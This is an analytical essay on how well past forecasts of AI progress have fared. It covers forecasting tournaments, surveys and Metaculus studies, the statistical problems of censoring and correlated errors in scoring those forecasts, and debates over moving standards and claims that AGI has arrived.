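The panel's reasons help explain the error. Those who gave low numbers pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One mathematician contrasted these problems with olympiad problems, which gifted students can solve in an afternoon with known techniques. Some respondents also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so part of their doubt was about the award process. Those who gave high numbers mostly pointed to AI's olympiad medals and its rising scores on harder tests, and expected the trend to continue.

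Forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Some panelists were therefore far less surprised by the events of 2026 than the median suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

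Among the physical tasks, AI could not fold laundry as well as people by 2023, so the 2016 forecast for that task was too early. The forecast for Angry Birds was also too early, though the game is not physical and only requires judging how objects will fly and fall. The 2016 respondents expected robots to assemble any Lego set and to beat the best human runners over five kilometres by 2026. Neither date had come when Levermore and Alexander scored the list. By 2022, researchers had moved the Lego date to 2027 and the race date to 2032.

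### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The olympiad question was part of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The tournament also asked about three benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. AI did better than expected on all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual results.

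| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because better language models raise all the scores at once. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives a chance of being this wrong on all four of about one in 500 for the experts and about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Given the dependence, it is fair to conclude that each group made one large error about language models, and that the superforecasters' error was larger.

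In the same tournament, these forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about new technology probably does not explain their underestimates of AI. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

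Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

An experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt suggests that some of the error came from not knowing what AI could already do. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Its forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. Most of that jump came from a single system, Minerva. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that superforecasters in the tournament's first round gave only a 5% chance that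 the 2024 score would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. He thinks the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Forecasts in Steinhardt's second year were more accurate. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts and his reasons for them. A year later, the MATH score was slightly lower than his median and the MMLU score somewhat higher, both well within his range. Metaculus forecasters did about as well as he did or slightly better. He ranked the tournament's experts next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

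*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated benchmark progress. That describes the first year well enough, but it omits that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were about right in the second. People who followed the field closely could at least sometimes forecast benchmarks a year ahead.

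### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey at the start of 2025 are the best example of this. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and an AI newsletter, and the respondents expected HLMI far sooner than researchers in general did. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
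|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

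RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 1 matches a solution by human experts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that by May 2025, AI given 32 hours had already passed the median human expert. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, and this result gave the forecasters some help. Their forecast of 40% was still bold, and it was almost exactly right.

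Assuming that a fast trend will continue can make a forecast too high. Scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, and respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing to about 90% overshot. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, but this turned out not to be much of an obstacle.

The largest error was in AI revenue, which respondents underestimated. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The $4.7 billion starting figure was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the result, so the bad starting figure explains only part of the error. The same respondents overestimated how much people would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology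 the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

LEAP's members were further off. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most of the panel. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group, asked earlier about the same benchmark, was nearly exact, while most of LEAP's expert panel was more than a year too late. This comparison seems to me the clearest sign in the record that an error can come from the forecasters rather than the task.

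Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle have also become outdated quickly. The research group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. In a spring 2026 survey, LEAP's experts expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the survey had closed.

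Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she forecast the horizon at 50% success, which then stood at about five hours. If a horizon h₀ doubles every d years, then after t years it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

The horizon doubled about every 0.58 years from 2019 to 2025, and extending that trend gives roughly 16 hours by the end of 2026. Extending the faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 0.32 years, gives about 43 hours. Cotra chose 24 hours as her median and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

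In February, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra withdrew her forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate was only half her original year-end median, but she changed her mind because AI had reached that point with ten months to go. The estimate's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to test. Her first forecast may well prove too late, but the February result alone did not show that it was.

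Todd describes making much the same mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and progress then followed the fast one. Choosing the midpoint is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the forecasts will be too late as long as the faster trend holds.

### Which tasks and which forecasters

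Recent task forecasts have been too late more often than too early, though this depends heavily on the task. The tendency is strongest in mathematics, where some forecasts were decades too late. Levermore found that progress since the 2016 forecasts had been faster than predicted in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did have some idea which tasks AI would master first. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31. By contrast, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to master tasks and the actual order.

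Forecasts that AI would take over a job have done worse than forecasts about tests. AI Forecast Ledger marks two of the job forecasts as missed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals also have to trust and adopt a system before it can replace anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

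Amodei's miss fits a wider pattern among company leaders. In Todd's comparison, the dates they predicted were mostly a little too early, while superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts fell in between. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. On that record, a reader in 2025 would have done better to add up to a year to the company leaders' dates than to use the superforecasters' dates unchanged.

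## Why counting resolved forecasts misleads

Comparing the two records by counting only resolved forecasts can mislead, because forecasts do not resolve in random order. For some questions, the first forecasts to resolve are those whose events happened early, while for others the only ones resolved so far are those whose deadlines passed without the event.

Statisticians call a case censored when the event has not happened by the time they look, so they know only how long the wait has been so far. The records for specific AI tasks and for general AI are both censored, but in opposite directions.

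Until general AI arrives, we can mark a forecast of it wrong only after the predicted date has passed, which means the forecast was too early. No forecast can be shown to be too late before then, so the lack of too-late errors in the record of general AI forecasts is not evidence about the forecasters.

A question about when AI will reach a narrow milestone resolves when AI succeeds, so the first in any batch to resolve are those where AI was quick. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because the traveller could not yet know that it was no. Likewise, if someone in 2026 grades the resolved questions about whether AI will do something by 2040, nearly all the answers will be yes.

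Together, these two effects can produce the familiar pattern, in which general forecasts look too early and narrow ones too late, even if every forecaster is well calibrated.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a forecaster gives dates for 100 tasks, each with a median of ten years. The spread is lognormal, which means that the natural logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the probability then lies between 3.7 and 27 years. Suppose also that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so that events happen exactly as often as the forecasts imply. The chance that a task happens within t years is

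F(t) = Φ(ln(t/10))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For five years this gives Φ(−0.69), or 24.4%.

After five years, then, AI has done about 24 of the tasks, all before their median dates. Someone who counts resolved questions will find 24 forecasts that were too late and none that were too early. The errors will also look large, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. AI did half of the 24 tasks within about three years, so the typical forecast seems to be seven years too late.

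Waiting helps only slowly.

| Years since the forecast | Tasks done | Done before the median date | Done after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| 40 | 92 | 50 | 42 |

Even after twenty years, about two thirds of the completed tasks were finished sooner than forecast. Counting overdue tasks as too-early forecasts would balance the numbers of too-early and too-late forecasts from year ten onwards, but no task is overdue before then.

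The tally also doesn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Two more people could forecast the same tasks with the same spread, one with a median of six years and the other with a median of twenty. After five years, each would also have 24 forecasts that were too late and none that were too early, even though the person with the six-year median expects everything too soon.

### Scoring at a fixed date

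The remedy is to pick a date, work out the probability each forecaster gave to each task being done by then, and compare that with what happened, including the tasks AI has not done. By year five, the forecaster with the six-year median expected AI to have done 43 tasks, the one with the ten-year median 24, and the one with the twenty-year median 8. AI had done 24, so the first forecaster's dates were too early, the second's were right and the third's were too late.

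The Brier score depends heavily on whether it covers only the completed tasks or all of them. The perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.57 on the 24 completed tasks, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, but 0.18 on all 100. Levermore also used a fixed date when he scored the 2016 survey for the research group Rethink Priorities. He later changed his mind about two of the tasks and corrected the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

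Scoring only the forecasts of events that have already happened can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that eventually fail and several forecasters predicting when. One forecaster had the right probabilities, and another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those products, the too-early forecaster got the best score, 0.237, against 0.315 for the one with the right probabilities (lower is better). When they scored all the products at six months, the order reversed: the too-early forecaster scored 0.275 and the correct one 0.232.

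For the second calculation they used a score that handles unfinished cases. If τ is the scoring date, t the date of the event and F(s) the forecast probability that it happens by date s, the score is

∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. The formula therefore adds up the squared error on the question "has it happened by now?" for every date until τ. An event that has not happened by τ counts as 0 throughout, so the formula penalises any probability the forecaster put on its happening by each date. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the idea to observation periods of varying length, provided the cut-off is unrelated to when the event would have happened.

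Most early forecasters of AI gave a single date and no probabilities. Taggart and colleagues show that such a date can still be scored fairly if it is a median. Their method replaces the forecast date, the event date, or both with the scoring date τ if they fall after it, then takes the difference between the two. Scored in 2026, Minsky's date of about 1997 for general AI has an error of 29 years so far. The survey dates of 2047 and 2116 both have an error of zero, because nothing observed by 2026 can show which is more accurate. No such method exists for a forecaster's mean date, because the mean depends on how late the latest possible dates are.

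Epidemiologists make the same correction during an outbreak, when the people with the longest incubation periods have not fallen ill yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an estimate of the incubation period for early COVID-19 that rose from 3.49 days to 4.69 days after the correction. This raised the estimated quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases from ten days to fourteen.

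The results of the 2022 forecasting tournament are partly vulnerable to this problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, and the next batch comes due in 2030. The olympiad question asked in what year AI would succeed, so if AI had failed in 2025, the question would presumably have stayed open and been left out of the results. The three benchmark questions do not have this weakness. Without the olympiad question, the average probability given to the actual outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. Both groups still underestimated AI, but by somewhat less than the headline figures suggest.

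The surprises in the 2022 researcher survey also remain after the correction, because Alexander's comparison covered all 32 tasks, including those AI had not done.

### Studies of Metaculus

People who have analysed the hundreds of AI questions on Metaculus ran into the same difficulty. The earliest analysis, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved questions. By then, seven of the site's 41 date questions about AI had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. Taken alone, that looks like strong evidence that forecasters expected AI advances to come later than they did.

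The analyst suspected a selection effect, so also checked the date questions that had not resolved. Forecasters had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by that time. Even on the lowest reading of those probabilities, nearly six of the eleven should have resolved, but only four had. If anything, this suggests the forecasters had expected AI too soon, but eleven questions is a very small sample, and one of the unresolved questions arguably should have counted as resolved.

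The analyst therefore set the date questions aside and looked for bias in the others. On 16 questions that asked for a number, progress was faster than predicted in eight cases and slower in eight. Only two of the answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, when about eight should have, so the forecasters were overconfident but not biased towards faster or slower progress. On 41 questions about whether something would happen by a deadline, the median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the events would happen, and 11 did. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress.

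Metaculus's own 2023 study covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. The community's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, somewhat better than always answering 50%. This score is better than it looks, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters score badly on questions whose outcomes are close to a coin toss. In a simulation, such forecasters did worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. But the study measured the size of the errors and not their direction, and it used only resolved questions, so we can't use it to determine whether forecasters expected AI too early or too late.

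Prieto's own study is more useful for that purpose. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, which Metaculus ran as a tournament with prize money. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. A question about next June's benchmark score comes due in June whether progress is fast or slow, which removes most of the selection effect. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

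For each of the 69 questions, Prieto calculated how much of the forecast probability lay below the true value. If the forecasts were unbiased, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 would mean that AI had progressed more than forecasters expected. He found no sign of bias across the questions as a whole, but when he split them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic measures, but by no more than chance could explain.

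The benchmark result agrees with the later record of specific tasks, and selection by date cannot easily explain it. The overestimates are harder to interpret. Prieto points out that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts made since.

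The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, but their average score was well below the site's average for numerical questions. When progress fell short of the median forecast, the result landed in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution more than half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen only a fifth of the time.

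Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this selection bias across all of Metaculus's topics. He collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions in August 2024 and found 35 whose deadlines were still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions, under 2% of the total, made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent, relative to the forecasts, than they were in the rest of the data. Lehmann recommends dropping any question whose deadline has not passed or, better, asking forecasters for a probability for each year, which analysts can score at any time. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record.

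Removing the selection may reveal a real bias in the opposite direction. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) kept only questions that had to have an answer by August 2024. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, those with a fixed date, such as an election result, happened 23.2% of the time, while those that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time.

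Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to how Metaculus awards points. A forecaster collects points as soon as the event happens but has to wait until the deadline if it does not, so anyone who prefers points sooner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event. The gap remained when they compared the same forecaster's answers on similar topics. People might also overestimate the chance of change when a question is open-ended, which would produce much the same gap. Only about 3% of the forecasts on events without a fixed date concerned AI, so the result may not apply to AI milestones, but it does show that a count of early successes could hide a tendency to expect things too soon.

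### Why many errors may count as one

Scoring at a fixed date corrects the direction of the tally, but the tally can still look like stronger evidence than it is. According to the 2021 analysis, if the forecasts were sound, there was a 2.5% chance of so few successes on its 41 deadline questions. That figure depends on the questions being independent, and they probably were not, because a few months of slow AI progress would have caused many of them to resolve as failures together.

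The problem is most severe for general AI, since every forecast of it waits on the same event. Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions would not be 95 independent errors even if none of the forecasters had ever heard of the others. If general AI arrives in 2080 instead of 2040, all 95 errors move by forty years in the same direction. A standard formula gives the number of independent errors that would tell us as much about the average error as n related ones:

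n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. If the uncertainty about when general AI will arrive is as wide as the disagreement among forecasters, ρ is 0.5, and the 95 predictions carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding a thousand more forecasters would hardly change that. Everyone who promised general AI by 1980 was wrong, but their errors all come from the single fact that it did not arrive by then.

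Forecasts of narrow milestones resolve on different events, but many of those events have a common cause. When a company releases a better language model, scores tend to rise on many tests at once. ChatGPT, for example, accounted for five of the surprises in the 2022 survey. Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects. Some of the correlation comes from comparing models of different ages, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything.

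Other researchers measure the same thing by calculating how much of the variation in models' scores a single combined score can explain, and the result depends heavily on the tests.

- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90%, for 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, for a broader set of benchmarks.
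- *Messier* (2026), which covers AI agents, puts it at 54.8% across five groups of tasks, such as programming and office work, but only 25% to 33.5% across individual benchmarks.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for why scores rise together. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be paying to improve many separate abilities at the same time. Which one is right doesn't matter for counting errors, because either way a forecaster who underestimates the next generation of models will be wrong about many tasks at once.

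These figures are for models' scores, and forecast errors could be more or less closely correlated. But if the correlation between errors were also 0.5, nine early milestones would provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, almost the same amount as the 95 general predictions.

Dependence also makes the results of fixed-date scoring much less certain. If the 100 tasks in the example were independent, the number done after five years would fall between 19 and 30 about 80% of the time. Suppose instead that half the variance in the logarithms of the waiting times is common to all the tasks, because they all depend on the pace of progress in language models. The forecasts are as well calibrated as before and the expected number is still 24, but the 80% range is now about 1 to 62. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result of around 60 or higher about one time in ten, so seeing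 AI do 60 of the tasks would not by itself show that the forecaster had badly underestimated AI.

More questions about the same generation of models do little to narrow that range. Tasks that depend on different advances narrow it more, as do forecasts from different periods. The 2016 survey is useful here because its list includes robotics and games as well as writing and coding.

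## How redefining solved tasks changes the score

Even a score taken at a fixed date depends on agreement about what counts as success, and people often change their minds soon after a machine succeeds. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck described how people repeatedly stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine solves it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people who understand how a system works tend to call it "just computation".

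*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

Redefining a solved task can mean two different things. One is a moved standard, where people raise a standard after a machine meets it, so that the machine still falls short. The other is dropping a failed proxy, a task that people thought only a generally intelligent machine could do until a machine without general intelligence did it. Dropping such a task corrects a mistake. *AI Evaluation* (2014) refers to failed proxies when it describes tasks that stop counting as AI problems "once they are solved without full-fledged intelligence".

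If a machine solves a task but lacks the abilities the task was supposed to stand for, the task was a poor proxy for them. If the machine has those abilities and people still refuse to give it credit, they have probably changed the standard.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that people stopped regarding arithmetic as part of intelligence because calculators made doing sums by hand less valuable. The same may be happening to spelling and general knowledge. Such shifts change what people admire in one another but have no bearing on anyone's forecast of AI.

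### Chess

According to the history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers cared about chess because they believed that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. If they were right, a champion chess program would contain most of what a general AI needs.

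Deep Blue had very little general intelligence. It won in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes chess as "largely reduced to brute force search". Such a program can't translate a sentence or plan a journey. Chess therefore failed as a test of general intelligence, and people who stopped treating it as one were right.

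Observing people could not have shown that a machine might play superb chess and do nothing else, because every human chess champion can also hold a conversation and find the way home. Finding that out required building such a machine. Human players did offer some earlier evidence that chess skill differs from general intelligence, since many brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and plenty of brilliant people play mediocre chess.

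Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was thirty years too early, regardless of what chess turned out to show about intelligence. What it showed does matter for anyone who concluded from Deep Blue's win that general AI must be close.

Modern tests can mislead in the same way, partly because of their names. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) points out that researchers name benchmarks after the human skills they hope to measure, such as reading or answering questions. High scores then lead to headlines claiming that computers read better than people. Someone who later says that the computer can't read in the ordinary sense is correcting the label without changing the standard for reading.

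### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. They took the actual humans for human much less often, according to an article for the university by Erika Johnson.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus put little weight on such results. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that programs can pass by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that made news in 2014, so critics did not invent the objection to deal with GPT-4.5. The 73% figure also gives them some support, because judges who pick the machine more often than the people must have a poor idea of how people write.

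But Turing seems to have expected the objection. In 1948 he wrote that a person playing chess against a machine distinctly feels up against "something alive". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* takes this as evidence that he knew how readily people see a mind in a machine. It suggests that he chose ordinary people as judges anyway, partly because experts could explain a machine's intelligence away.

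Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-4.5, which passed the test, could also write programs, translate and answer questions about law or medicine, so it had much of the breadth that the test was supposed to detect. But it could not do most jobs unaided. The test was therefore a fair proxy for breadth in language but a poor one for HLMI, which covers every task. Critics who now give the test no weight at all have probably changed their standard somewhat, but denying that HLMI has arrived does not require such a change.

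### Research mathematics

In early 2026 the argument turned to the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI had solved. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were not impressed. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they wrote that the proofs mostly came from quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

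The point about obscurity was sensible when they made it, but it doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published that September. Generations of mathematicians had worked on that problem, and it carried a million-dollar prize. A critic can still say the solution only recombines known techniques, but most human proofs do a lot of that too. A critic who makes this objection to every new result ought to name a result that would count as more than recombination.

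Mathematics may still have failed as a proxy for general AI, though much less completely than chess did. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the scores that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, which it released the same month. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because each test's designers decide how hard to make it. Still, AI seems able to do first-rate mathematics before it can reliably do a lot of ordinary work.

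The researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect this order. They predicted that machines would prove theorems fit for top journals in about 2066, close to their date for HLMI, which suggests they thought such mathematics would be among the last things machines learned to do. Progress in such mathematics turned out to be a poor guide to when machines would learn other tasks.

### Experiments on moving standards

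Whether people raise their standards when machines improve is partly a psychological question. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do, such as using logic, communicating and remembering. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. They first asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each, and the ratings matched this division.

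*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. The researchers had also expected the AI group to rate the attributes that AI shares lower, but that group didn't.

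Santoro and Monin's own summary, which the psychology society SPSP published, reports the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. They collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Both accounts give the direction of the shift but not its size, so it may be small.

This supports only part of the usual story about the AI effect. People placed more value on what machines could not do, as we would expect if they were moving a standard, but they did not dismiss what machines could do. The question was also about being human rather than about intelligence, and someone can think love is essential to being human without requiring it of an intelligent machine.

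Experiments on art come closer to a clean test because researchers can change the label without changing the work. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less and judged it less creative when it was labeled as AI-made. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, about 250 participants reported weaker emotion when they thought the artist was an AI, a fairly small effect of 0.35 standard deviations. They also rated the artist as less sensitive, a larger effect of 0.68 standard deviations.

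*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports a result similar to Santoro and Monin's finding that thinking about machines raised people's opinion of what humans do. In a representative sample of 709 Americans, people rated a painting labelled as human-made more creative if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made.

The picture stays the same in these experiments, so participants can't have discovered that painting was easier than it looked. The more natural explanation is that their standard changed, but it isn't the only one. A person may reasonably think that effort and intention are part of creativity, and the label gives information about both. We also don't know how far the public's feelings about paintings carry over to researchers judging a mathematical proof.

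### What happens to forecasts of solved tasks

If people decide that a task requires no intelligence after AI does it, how much forecasts about that task still matter depends on what they are used for. The superforecasters who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance made a poor forecast, and it would be equally poor if everybody now agreed that olympiad problems require no intelligence. Forecasters' record of expecting AI to do narrow tasks later than it did is therefore still just as good evidence of how well people forecast AI.

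A solved task may lose some of its value as evidence that general AI is coming sooner when people decide it didn't require general intelligence. The transfer argument needs a link between the task and general ability, and that link is weak or missing if the task was a poor proxy. If people have only raised their standard for what impresses them, the link is as strong as before, because neither the task nor the machine has changed.

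Discarding solved tasks would badly distort the score. In the earlier example of the perfectly calibrated forecaster, AI has done 76 of the 100 tasks after twenty years. If critics remove those tasks because they never required intelligence, the remaining 24 are all overdue, and the forecaster would seem to have expected everything too soon. Counting only the solved tasks created the opposite distortion, making the same forecaster's predictions look too late after five years.

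### Claims that general AI has arrived

In 2026, some of the most prominent people in the industry lowered the bar for AGI. Critics had previously worried mainly about people raising it. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading labs are now trying to remove it.

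OpenAI and Microsoft briefly had a formal procedure for deciding when AGI had arrived. Huxiu's *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026) traces their contract, which defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under terms agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had built such a system. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so a low bar would have benefited OpenAI financially at Microsoft's expense. In April 2026 the companies replaced the panel's ruling with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence.

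Just over four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Huxiu notes that the same post mentioned how many of Nvidia's systems had trained Astra and how many more chips were on the way. AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so their statements can't resolve anyone's forecast.

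*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that this problem is general. Many definitions of AGI come from the companies building it, and each tends to reflect what that company's best model does well. It cites Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who has speculated that current models have already reached a kind of AGI and pointed to how well her company's model writes code.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In early 2026, the journal *Nature* published a more careful case that AI is already general, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. As Johnson describes the argument, they define general intelligence as breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those areas. They reject several requirements that people often place on machines but not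 on each other. They argue that a machine should not have to know everything or avoid all mistakes, because no person does. It should not need a working body either, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

They also arrange the evidence in three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best large language models (LLMs) have reached the first two, and that hardly any humans reach the third. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

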